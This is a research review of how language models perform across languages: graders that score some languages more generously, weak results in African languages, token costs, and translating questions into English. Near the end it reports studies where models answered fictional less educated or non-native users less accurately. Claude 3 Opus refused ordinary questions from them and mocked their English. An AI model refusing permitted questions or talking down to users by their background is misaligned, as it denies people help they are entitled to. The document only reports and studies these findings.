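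The books are another possible explanation, because each language had a different one. The English book was *Little Women*, the German one *The Magic Mountain*, and the Polish one the third volume of *Nights and Days*. Some mistakes came from the plot. In German, a small Qwen model answered 1600 because a character in *The Magic Mountain* lives 1,600 metres above sea level. In Chinese, o3-mini had to find the number for the word "book" and answered 2, because the narrator of the story describes a book filled with the two characters for "eat people". Different books might have changed the order of the languages.

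The Polish lead also depended heavily on one model, o3-mini, which scored 92% in Polish and 67% in English at 128,000 tokens. Averaged over six models, that difference alone would put Polish about four points ahead, roughly its whole lead in the published ranking. The model often answered "none" when the number was in the text. Telling the models that the answer might be missing lowered accuracy across all the models by 32% at this length, so some of the errors came from too much caution rather than poor understanding of the language.

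The texts were also the same length in tokens, not in words. Polish usually needs more tokens per word than English, so the models probably had fewer words to search in Polish.

Kim and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that more directly tested which language to prompt in. They kept the book in the same language and varied the instructions between English, Polish and Korean. With an English book of 64,000 tokens, accuracy was 91% with English instructions and 71% with Korean ones. With a Korean book of 128,000 tokens, it was 78% with English instructions and 61% with Korean ones. Polish instructions also worked better than Korean ones with Korean books. In early 2025, someone with a very long Korean document therefore had some reason to write the instructions in English, at least when looking for a particular detail.

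OneRuler provides better evidence about long documents in languages with little text online. The gap between the five languages with the most Wikipedia articles and the five with the fewest grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 points at 128,000. A model that handles a short text in Swahili may therefore fail with a long report in the same language. Most chatbot questions are far shorter than the shortest text in this test, so the large gaps don't apply to them.

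### When the grader is more generous in one language

Multiple-choice answers and planted numbers are easy to mark automatically. For explanations and advice, researchers often have another language model grade the answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that these graders tend to give the same answer a higher score when it is written in a language with less text online.

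The study used eight models to grade existing pairs of questions and answers in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Four were general language models that gave marks from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. Since the content was the same in every language, a fair grader should have given each language about the same average score.

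The average marks on the scale from 1 to 5 differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received the highest marks, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models were strictest in English. Two other graders, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.55 to 1.28 points depending on the grader and the type of question.

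A shift of this size can hide a real language gap. Suppose a chatbot's answers deserve an average of 4.2 in English and 3.7 in Hindi, but the grader adds 0.5 points to everything in Hindi. The published scores will be 4.2 in both languages, and a Hindi speaker will wrongly conclude that switching to English wouldn't help. If the Hindi answers deserved 3.9, they would score 4.4 and appear better than the English ones.

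The effect can be larger when a test counts how many answers pass a fixed mark. In the reward models' main results, the share of answers that passed the same mark differed by up to 43 points between languages. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one answer to the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" accepted the premise, and a better one challenged it. A reward model preferred the better answer in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English, which failed, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which passed.

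Researchers usually check graders by testing whether they pick the better of two answers in the same language, which doesn't detect this problem. These graders often picked the better answer more than 90% of the time, but a grader can rank several chatbots correctly in Hindi and still be wrong about whether they do better in Hindi or in English.

Zhou and colleagues found that the graders gave higher scores when they were less certain about a text, but this did not fully explain the difference between languages. The same bias might have contributed to a surprising result in *HealMed*, where GPT-5.5 gave GPT-5.4's medical answers a higher average in Zulu than in English, but Zhou and colleagues tested neither GPT-5.5 nor Zulu. Researchers could check by giving the grader the same answers in both languages before comparing chatbots' scores.

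## Low-resource languages: weaker answers, higher cost and lower use

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and most of them have very little text online. In FineWeb2, a collection of over 4 billion non-English web documents, Russian accounts for 13.3% of the documents and all African languages together for less than 0.5% (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026, *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*).

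### Seven tasks in 14 African languages

Azime and colleagues compared nine models on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. They published the results in October 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score in the African languages.

| Task | GPT-4.1 in English | GPT-4.1 in 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 |
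| Identifying the topic of a text | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| Knowledge questions | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 |
| Translation from English or French | 73.1 | 47.3 | 25.8 |
| Average | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |

The translation scores measure overlap with a reference translation. The others are percentages of correct answers.

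The 14-point gap between GPT-4.1's scores in English and the African languages is probably an underestimate. The current version of *AfroBench* (2023), the larger collection from which AfroBench-Lite comes, reports that GPT-4o, an older model, scored 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages on the same tasks. GPT-4.1's gap is therefore about five points smaller, but four of those points came from its lower score in English. In English reading comprehension, GPT-4.1 scored about 20 points below Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model. It may have lost points there by giving answers in a form that the marking program didn't recognise.

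A model's English score is a poor guide to how well it performs in African languages. Gemma 3 27B, which anyone can download, scored 79.5 in English, almost as high as GPT-4.1, but only 52.6 in the African languages.

### Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Wolof

The average for 14 languages combines some that GPT-4o handled fairly well with others that it handled badly. These are its scores on one of the tests in *IrokoBench* (2024):

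| Language | GPT-4o | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86.2 | – |
| French | 78.7 | 7.5 |
| Swahili | 72.5 | 13.7 |
| Hausa | 69.2 | 17.0 |
| Yoruba | 63.5 | 22.7 |
| Wolof | 49.5 | 36.7 |

The amount of text online explains much of the gap between the languages with the strongest and weakest results. *AfroBench* gives rough estimates of 2.4 gigabytes of web text in Swahili and 5 megabytes in Wolof, a nearly 500-fold difference. Swahili had the best results of the African languages in AfroBench-Lite, and Wolof was among the weakest.

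Yoruba was about as weak as Wolof in translation, although it did better on other tasks. Azime and colleagues attribute this to known faults in the FLORES texts the translation test uses. If the reference translation is wrong, a good Yoruba translation can get a low score.

Newer models have improved a great deal in some of these languages, as Anthropic's multiple-choice scores in Yoruba show, but such tests don't require a model to write in the language.

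### Understanding a language and writing in it

A chatbot has to understand the question and write an answer the person can read. GPT-4.1 identified the topic of a text almost as well in the African languages as in English, but its largest gap was in translation, where it had to write in the African language.

Sometimes a model doesn't reply in the right language. Azime and colleagues prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used a program to identify the language of each reply. It usually answered Swahili prompts in Swahili, but with Fon, Oromo, Tigrinya or Bambara it often failed or replied in English. The result depends on how well the program recognises these languages. An English reply is a minor nuisance for users who read English but useless to those who don't.

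Even a reply in the right language can miss part of the question. *AfroBench* includes a Yoruba problem in which Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five of the flowers don't grow. GPT-4o answered in Yoruba that he had 30 flowers. When the prompt included eight worked examples in Yoruba, it subtracted the five and answered 25. The model could therefore solve the problem, but it needed help that an ordinary user would not know to give.

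### Translating a text there and back

Writing in dozens of languages is hard to test because someone has to judge the results. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, avoided this by having each model translate English texts through four other languages in turn and back into English. The African sequence used Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, in that order.

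The researchers put 200 texts, including research abstracts and slang, through eight sequences of languages. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each final text with the original. Starting from 100, it deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a complete loss of meaning. A score of 80 is a common pass mark for a usable translation.

| Model | Three high-resource sequences | African sequence | Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | Average of the two low-resource sequences |
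|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 84.4 | 66.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking mode) | 88.9 | 58.5 | 28.9 | 43.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.6 | 74.8 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| GLM-5 (thinking mode) | 88.5 | 49.1 | 3.9 | 26.5 |

Averaged over both low-resource sequences, the best model, Gemini, fell from 91.0 to 75.4, and the next best fell to 43.7. Most of Gemini's loss came from the sequence with Quechua and Guarani, two indigenous languages of South America. In the African sequence, Gemini lost fewer than seven points, and Gemma 4 came second with 74.8. All the models except Gemini can be downloaded by anyone, so the results don't show how ChatGPT or Claude would do.

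A person who needs one answer in Hausa should also get a better text than these scores suggest, because the scores reflect errors accumulated over five translations. In the African sequence, 78.5% of Gemini's texts reached the pass mark. If every step were equally difficult and errors occurred independently, a success rate of about 95% per step would produce roughly that result (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

However, the test can miss clumsy wording. A Hausa sentence may be unnatural but clear enough for the model to turn back into good English. Skorobogat and colleagues checked 60 sentences with difficulties such as idioms and ambiguous words, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. They also noticed that strong models often carry awkward wording through to the final English. These results support using the test to compare models, but only Hausa readers can judge whether the Hausa is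 pleasant to read.

The researchers also compared the models' ranking with users' votes on LMArena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers. The two rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Rankings from a multilingual mathematics test and a multiple-choice test did not match the votes. The researchers argue that such tests mainly measure reasoning and factual knowledge. But the comparison covered only six versions of open models and seven high-resource languages, so it is unclear whether speakers of Hausa or Quechua would agree with the scores.

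The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did much better in smaller European languages. It scored 90.2 in a sequence of Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish and Lithuanian, almost the same as in the high-resource sequences. Gemma 4's score fell to 76.0. Icelandic has few speakers but far more text online than many African languages with millions of speakers.

### Choosing the grammatical sentence

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested whether models can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each of their 121,305 pairs contains a correct sentence and a copy with one wrong word form, such as "Many details remains" instead of "Many details remain". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

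The test covers 101 languages. The table shows averages for the largest model in each of six open families, before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant.

| Web text in the language | Examples | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion tokens | English, Russian, Spanish | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 to 100 billion tokens | Portuguese, Dutch, Turkish | 93.9% | 89.9% |
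| 10 million to 1 billion tokens | Gujarati, Welsh, Breton | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| Up to 10 million tokens | Abkhaz, Gothic | 65.3% | 62.5% |

The lowest group includes extinct languages such as Gothic and Hittite, so its 62.5% is a poor guide to what speakers of living languages would experience. The group that includes Welsh is a better guide. After assistant training, the models got about one pair in five wrong in that group, compared with about one in 18 in the group that includes English.

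Assistant training lowered scores in every group. As a share of the models' score above chance, the loss was about 7% in the top group, 13% in the group that includes Welsh and 18% in the lowest. This pattern would fit with training mostly in English, but the developers have not published enough about their methods to confirm it.

The assistants did slightly better when a short introduction told them which language the sentence was in. Their average over all languages rose from 78.3% to 80.1% with an introduction in English, and to 80.6% with one in the language itself. Using the language itself helped most in low-resource languages.

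The test covers only grammatical agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, and only open models without extended reasoning, so it doesn't show how well a leading chatbot would write a letter in Welsh.

### What the extra tokens cost

A good answer in a low-resource language can still cost more, because developers charge businesses by the token. Somide found that, on the tokenizer GPT-5 uses, Hausa needs 1.35 times as many tokens per word as English, Wolof 1.52 times, Swahili 1.54 times, Yoruba 1.85 times and Amharic 7.4 times.

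Those ratios understate the cost of Yoruba, which tends to use more words for the same content. Câmara's ratios for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 3.14 for Yoruba and 6.76 for Amharic, are better for comparing prices because they cover the whole text.

Suppose a question takes 25 tokens in English and the answer 400, and that the developer charges $10 per million tokens for both. If the ratios from the Declaration hold for this conversation, the costs are:

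| | English | Yoruba | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the question | 25 | 79 | 169 |
| Tokens in the answer | 400 | 1,256 | 2,704 |
| Total | 425 | 1,335 | 2,873 |
| Cost of 100,000 such conversations | $425 | $1,335 | $2,873 |

A clinic or a farm advice service would therefore pay almost seven times as much to answer in Amharic as in English. People who use a free chatbot or pay a fixed monthly fee don't pay this extra cost, but they may wait longer for an answer, because the model writes one token at a time. The model can also process only about 15% as much content at once in Amharic as in English.

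Better tokenizers reduce the problem. Across the African languages that Somide measured, words took an average of 3.31 times as many tokens as English words with GPT-4's tokenizer and 2.38 times as many with Gemma 4's, the best of those compared.

### Fewer people use AI

In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries where a low-resource language predominates, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. These figures come from *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), which used Microsoft's estimates for 147 countries and territories. Many of the countries with low use are also poor, and many people there have no internet access.

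To separate language from these other causes, the researchers gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource group in income, electricity, internet access and age structure. This reduced the difference from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1. On this estimate, language explains less than a fifth of the original difference.

The researchers describe the 2.1 points as a shortfall of about 20% because they divide them by the actual level of about 10%. This means the number of users would be about a fifth higher without the language barrier. Actual use is about 17% lower than the 12.1% they would expect without that barrier.

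The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 38%. Three other statistical methods gave differences of 1.7 to 2.3 points, but for two of them the interval just included zero. After weighting, the comparison group provided only as much information as about 21 countries would.

The researchers grouped countries by dominant language, which can hide what people actually speak. Benin and Angola count as high-resource, presumably because of French and Portuguese, even though many people there speak other languages at home. Côte d'Ivoire counts as low-resource, although its official language is French, like Benin's. Such mistakes could make the estimated effect too small, and other classifications gave similar or larger estimates.

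More seriously, the calculation did not adjust for education. Countries where most people speak low-resource languages may also have fewer people with the schooling or office jobs that lead others to use AI. The study also did not measure the quality of chatbots' answers, so it can't show that poor answers discouraged people from using chatbots, although lower use is what one would expect if they did.

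### People who cannot switch to English

People who know English can avoid many of these problems. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* reports that English was overrepresented in African and Asian Copilot conversations. Most of the students in Curaçao and Aruba used mainly English with AI, although they spoke Papiamentu at home. Records like these provide little information about people who know no English.

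Azime and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to native speakers and local technologists in several African countries. Most had difficulty finding anything online in their own languages. They mentioned Google Translate more than any other language tool, but often doubted how well it worked. The researchers don't report how many people answered, and an online form can't reach people who are offline.

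Switching to a widely spoken language other than English can also help. Many Wolof speakers in Senegal learn French at school, and in the *IrokoBench* test, GPT-4o scored 29 points higher in French than in Wolof, about four-fifths of the gain from switching to English. Swahili may be a similar alternative for people who speak smaller East African languages.

People who speak only a low-resource language have neither option, and they can't check a doubtful answer by asking again in a stronger language. The model's confidence is little help either, as Grimbly found for African languages. Some people speak a language fluently but aren't used to writing it, because their schools taught in another one. A chatbot that accepts only typed questions would exclude many of them even if its answers were excellent.

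### Models built for Wolof and other African languages

In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026) at the telecommunications company Orange adapted models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to Wolof, which has about 23 million speakers. They wanted models that companies could run on their own computers, partly because Senegalese law can restrict the use of foreign cloud services.

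Their main obstacle was that they could collect only 13 million tokens of ordinary Wolof writing, too little for further training on raw text. Instead, they trained existing Qwen models on example requests and responses, most of which they had translated into Wolof with Google Translate. Two native speakers rated 50 translated sentences at an average of 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof. The researchers also added pairs of French and Wolof texts, because translated examples can't fully replace original Wolof.

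The researchers tried blending the adapted models with the originals to preserve their performance in French and English. They tested the resulting models on 63 tasks and found the two largest competitive with much bigger commercial systems. Orange is now testing the models in customer service, where it hopes to reach several million people.

Adapting a model to low-resource languages doesn't always work. AfroLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B for Swahili, Xhosa, Zulu, Yoruba and Hausa, scored 19.3 on *AfroBench*, while the original Llama scored 28.6. *AfroBench* covers 64 African languages, most of which AfroLlama was not meant for, but the result shows that a model can lose general ability when developers adapt it. *NaijaFacts* (2026) describes a more recent attempt, Nigeria's N-ATLaS, which was trained on about 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

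Training on good data for a single task has brought clearer gains. On the *AfroBench* tasks that had training data, older and smaller models trained for one task at a time averaged 70.4, compared with 58.9 for the best general model. These specialised models can't hold a conversation, but a bank or a clinic could use one to sort incoming messages.

Speakers need to check the data, particularly when a language model wrote it. Lecorvé and colleagues mention a published set of Wolof questions and answers that a language model generated. When they tested that model, they found it wasn't capable in Wolof.

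## Writing in English oneself, or having the question translated

A Romanian speaker who expects better answers in English can write the question in English or have a separate program or the chatbot itself translate it before the chatbot answers, which is called translate-first prompting. Translation has helped small models a great deal, and it helps even large models in languages such as Yoruba. It now makes little difference to strong models in Spanish, German or Chinese.

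### What translation did for models of 2023

In *Is Translation All You Need?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of putting the same tasks to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The six tasks, which included school mathematics, matching causes with effects, and summarising news, together covered 24 languages. The table shows ChatGPT's average scores when it reasoned step by step. The group of languages with less web text is broad and includes Korean and Arabic as well as Swahili and Quechua.

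| Question | Reasoning | Eight languages with more web text | Sixteen languages with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | Native language | 53.8 | 41.8 |
| Native language | English | 59.6 | 49.6 |
| Translated by NLLB, a free model | English | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Translated by Google | English | 61.4 | 59.0 |

In the languages with more text, most of the gain came from reasoning in English, and Google's translation added less than two points. A Spanish speaker could therefore have got most of the benefit by asking in Spanish and telling ChatGPT to think in English. In the languages with less text, translating the question added another nine points.

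The largest gains were in mathematics. ChatGPT solved 10% of the Telugu problems when it reasoned in Telugu, 43% when it first translated them into English itself, and 67% when Google translated them. In Swahili, its own translations worked slightly better than Google's (75% against 74%), so people didn't always need a separate translation program.

These tests favour translation because many of them were written in English and then translated into the other languages. Translating them back roughly restores the original, which isn't possible for a question that a person first thought of in Japanese.

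Liu and colleagues therefore also tested real requests from ShareGPT, a site where people published their ChatGPT conversations, using up to 100 in each of ten languages. Each model answered the original request and an English version from Google Translate. The second answer was then translated back with the same tool, and GPT-4o scored both answers from 1 to 10. With ChatGPT, the answer to the original request scored higher more often in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, and results were mixed in languages with less available text. With Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English text, the answer to the translated request scored higher more often in all ten languages.

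On the translated route, Google translated the answer as well as the question, so some of ChatGPT's losses in Japanese may come from awkward Japanese in the returned answer rather than from a worse answer in English. A user who reads English could skip the second translation.

Native-language questions also produced higher scores on some school exams in language and social science. Translation into English lowered the Chinese scores of Qwen1.5 and Yi, which are strong in both languages, but raised Llama 2's scores in every language. Liu and colleagues conclude that native-language prompts are more promising for tasks that depend on culture or a deep understanding of the language, and expect the clearest advantage in models that know the language well. *CulturALL* (2026) also found that translating culture-bound questions into English lowered accuracy.

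### Romanian and Greek claims

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Each claim came with the fact-checkers' article, minus any sentences that gave away the verdict. The models had to choose between "Supported", "Refuted", "Not Enough Evidence" and "Conflicting Evidence". Each language had 190 claims, and GPT-4o-mini translated the Greek and Romanian ones into English.

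| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.00% | 58.42% |
| German | 70.53% | 63.68% |
| Greek | 24.74% | 46.84% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.21% | 51.05% |
| Romanian | 17.89% | 34.21% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.53% | 42.63% |

Llama gained 39 points in Greek and 33 in Romanian, while Qwen gained 4 and 8. Qwen had done much better than Llama in the original languages, so it had less to gain.

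Shah attributes part of the remaining gap with the English scores to context lost in translation. That may be right, but the English scores came from different claims, which may have been easier. Only the scores for a claim and its own translation can be compared directly.

Even that comparison has a weakness, because almost all the Greek and Romanian claims were false and none were labelled as supported, so a model that rejected everything would have scored very well. Llama may have understood the translated claims better, or it may just have been more likely to answer "Refuted" in English. A test with equal numbers of true and false claims would distinguish between these explanations.

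The scoring is also unclear. According to the paper, only refuted claims counted, and there were 109 of those in German. But Llama's German score of 70.53% is 134 out of 190, so it must cover more than those 109 claims.

### Native language, English, or both

A bilingual prompt contains the question in both languages, so the model gets the English it handles best as well as the original wording. Mitra and Agrawal (2026), in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, compared bilingual prompts with native-only and English-only ones, again on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. They used a reading test with four answer options and a harder knowledge test with ten.

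They also built two methods for deciding when to use both languages. The first starts with a native-only prompt. If the model's confidence is low, or if its better-calibrated inner layers give high confidence to a different answer, the method tries again with a bilingual prompt. The second identifies groups of languages in which the model tends to assign high confidence to wrong answers. For those languages, it has the model reason in the native language, then in English, and then reconcile the two.

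The table shows accuracy in the two languages that the study classed as lowest-resource, Urdu and Yoruba.

| Method | Llama, reading | Qwen, reading | Llama, knowledge | Qwen, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language only | 44.6% | 46.0% | 23.5% | 28.6% |
| English only | 44.3% | 85.4% | 29.4% | 35.9% |
| Both languages | 44.3% | 81.7% | 33.7% | 44.6% |
| Both languages when the model seems unsure | 55.2% | 71.1% | 28.6% | 38.0% |
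| Reasoning in each language, then reconciling | 69.7% | 83.6% | 34.1% | 51.4% |

The paper's summary reports gains of 25% to 37.7% in low-resource languages, which are percentage-point gains over native-only prompts on the reading test. The 37.7-point gain disappears when the comparison is with English-only prompts, with which Qwen scored 85.4%, against 83.6% with the more elaborate method. In the middle group (Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili), Qwen scored 63.0% on the reading test with that method, 66.3% with native-only prompts and 86.6% with English-only prompts. On the knowledge test, however, the method beat all three simple prompts for Qwen in every group.

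Llama's English-only scores look odd. The reading test has the same content in every language, so scores should hardly depend on whether a question came from French or Yoruba once the whole prompt is in English. Qwen's scores fit this, at 87.7% in the high-resource group and 85.4% in the lowest-resource group, but Llama's fell from 81.8% to 44.3%. Either some of the "English" prompts were only partly in English, or Llama often failed to give a usable answer.

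The failures in the paper's two worked examples are blank or invalid answers, so neither shows the model misreading one language while understanding the other. In the Bengali example, a passage explains that vision depends on the sensory organs of the visual system, and the question asks what the ability to see depends on. The model answered correctly when prompted in Bengali or in both languages, but gave a blank or invalid answer when prompted only in English. The Yoruba example is about performers in an opera by Camille Saint-Saëns who smoke cannabis on stage and encourage the audience to join in. The model gave blank or invalid answers in Yoruba and in English, and chose the right option only when prompted in both languages together.

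The tests came with English versions, so nobody had to translate anything. Real users would have to translate their questions, and the translations might contain mistakes. Users also can't see the confidence of a model's inner layers, though they could write the other method into a prompt.

### A larger model

*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, using multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. The table shows seven of the ten languages tested. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, which include the share of questions the model answered correctly in at least one version.

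| Language | Native | Translated | Right only when translated | Right only in the native language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% | 33.8% | 11.2% |

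For a Spanish speaker, translation corrected about four answers in a hundred and spoiled about four others. Some of those changes would probably have happened anyway if the model had answered the same Spanish question twice. For a Yoruba speaker, translation corrected three times as many answers as it spoiled.

The table omits Korean because its native score, 36.1%, is hard to believe. It is lower than the score for Yoruba, and it rose to 84.8% after translation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on too little Korean. But in the same study, the model scored 77.6% with another prompt that asked for a particular kind of step-by-step reasoning in Korean, so a fault in the basic Korean prompt or in the marking is more likely.

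The researchers also trained a program to choose between the native and the translated answer. It reached 82.3% across the ten languages, compared with 81.7% for always translating, but it requires the model to answer every question twice. Letting the model decide how to handle each question worked less well than always translating.

With a strong model, people can also leave their material in its original language and write only the instructions in English, but this may not be worth the effort. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 translated journalism between Spanish and Chinese. The average quality score was 8.33 with instructions in English or Spanish and 8.20 with instructions in Chinese. The content of the instructions mattered much more than their language.

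### What a translation can lose

One of the mathematics problems in Liu and colleagues' study shows how a small slip can change a question. In Chinese, it says that a robe takes 2 *pǐ* (a unit for cloth, roughly a bolt) of blue cloth and half that number of white, and asks how many *pǐ* it takes in total. The answer is 2 + 1 = 3.

Google translated the first *pǐ* as "bolts" but the second as "pieces", so the English question ends "How many pieces of fabric will it use in total?" In Chinese, readers can see from the repeated word that they should add up the quantities just given, but the translation loses that link. A bolt is a long roll that a tailor can cut into any number of pieces, so the question could now be about bolts (3), colours (one blue piece and one white, so 2), or the pieces the tailor cuts, which nobody could work out from the text.

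A model given only the English cannot tell that both words were the same in the original. It will probably guess 3, because school problems usually work that way. But a harmful guess would be more likely if a question about medicine switched between "tablets" and "doses".

The answer can change again when it is translated back into the user's language. "3 pieces" might be translated into Chinese with *kuài*, an ordinary word for a piece, which gives the reader a different unit from the one in the question. English also lacks some distinctions that the user may need in the reply. If a German asks for help with a letter to a landlord and has the result translated back, the formal *Sie* may become the familiar *du*.

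A bilingual prompt would prevent the first of these problems, since the model could check the English against the Chinese. Reading the translation before sending it would also work, but only for people who know enough English to notice the mistake.

In languages that a model handles badly, translating the question helps more on average than translation errors hurt. Among the 10% of questions with the worst translations in Wu and colleagues' study, DeepSeek still answered 67.3% correctly from the translation, compared with 53.2% from the original. Most of these questions came from low-resource languages. A model can answer a Yoruba question more accurately from a poor translation than from a well-written original.

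### When a chatbot is told that the user's English is weak

People who write in English themselves avoid the translator's mistakes but may make their own. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether models treat such people differently. They put 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 1,000 school science questions (SciQ) to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Each question followed a short self-introduction by an invented user. One was Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai, who says "my English, not so perfect, yes?" Another was Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling.

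On the misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for the non-native speakers than when there was no introduction. Claude and Llama also did worse on the science questions, though only by a looser statistical standard (p < 0.1). The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* (2026) describes significant drops for all three models on both tests, a stronger claim than the paper makes about GPT-4 on science. All the models did worst with the user who was both a non-native speaker and less educated.

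The paper shows the results for English proficiency in a chart without percentages. It does give figures for a related experiment, which varied the user's education and country. These are the scores on the science questions:

| Introduction | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
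| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude lost about 4 points when the user was a less educated American and 1 point when the user was a well-educated Iranian. It lost 26 points when the user was a less educated Iranian, far more than the other two losses combined. GPT-4's score hardly changed. Llama lost at least 11 points with any introduction, and more with the educated American than with the educated Iranian, so its losses seem to have come from the extra text rather than the user's background.

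Part of Claude's drop came from refusals. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions that came without an introduction. For example, it declined to tell the Russian villager which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when the question came without an introduction. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users, including imitations of broken English.

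The users were fictional and, as the researchers acknowledge, rather crudely drawn. The questions were in correct English, so the experiment shows how models from 2024 reacted to a description of the user, not how well they understood imperfect English. The result could still matter for chatbots that remember personal details from earlier conversations.

### Real non-native writing

*Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) collected 12,519 English prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers. The participants received a task, often with the answer the model should give, and wrote the missing part of the prompt in their own words. This is the best evidence on real writing, although the five models it tested are now old too.

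On tasks with one correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time with native speakers' prompts and 93% with non-native speakers'. For the other four models, the gap was one point or less. When guessing the star rating a writer meant to give in a food review, the models did better with non-native speakers' reviews, because they often read native speakers' reviews as more positive than intended. GPT-4o scored 84% on non-native speakers' reviews and 77% on native speakers'.

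Telling a model whether the writer was a native speaker had a much larger effect than the writing itself. Reusens and colleagues instructed the models to respond as if to a native or a non-native speaker. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on prompts by non-native speakers fell from 87% to 63% when they were labelled as non-native, but stayed at 87% when they were labelled as native. Its accuracy on prompts by native speakers also fell to 63% when they were labelled as non-native. Sonnet had answered several questions in Spanish, French or Indonesian, apparently because the label suggested that the person would prefer another language. The labels had little effect on GPT-4o. At least with a model like Sonnet, apologising for one's English could reduce accuracy more than any mistakes in it.

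Most of these writers rated their English at C1 or C2, the two highest levels on the European scale, so the results are weak evidence about people who can barely write a question in English.

### Weaker English, simulated

To cover lower levels, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model, Qwen3-32B, write English versions of real requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, mostly for help with writing. Their study, *Lost in Translation*, is separate from the one on digestion with the same name. The English versions varied in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation, with four levels of quality for each. The researchers then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

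Requests written one level better in a single respect got answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but a poorly organised request with a narrow vocabulary tended to get an answer with the same faults. This disadvantages people who want help with a job application because their English is weak.

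Content and mechanics mattered most. But requests scored lowest on content when their ideas were vague or off-topic, which can happen to native speakers too. When the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was even associated with slightly worse answers. The study therefore gives people more reason to worry about leaving out details than about using the wrong tense.

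*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) also simulated learners' mistakes, in requests for translations. Spelling-type errors made the translations worse, while clumsy phrasing did not, but the choice of prompt affected quality more than the errors did. A spell checker may therefore prevent much of the harm.

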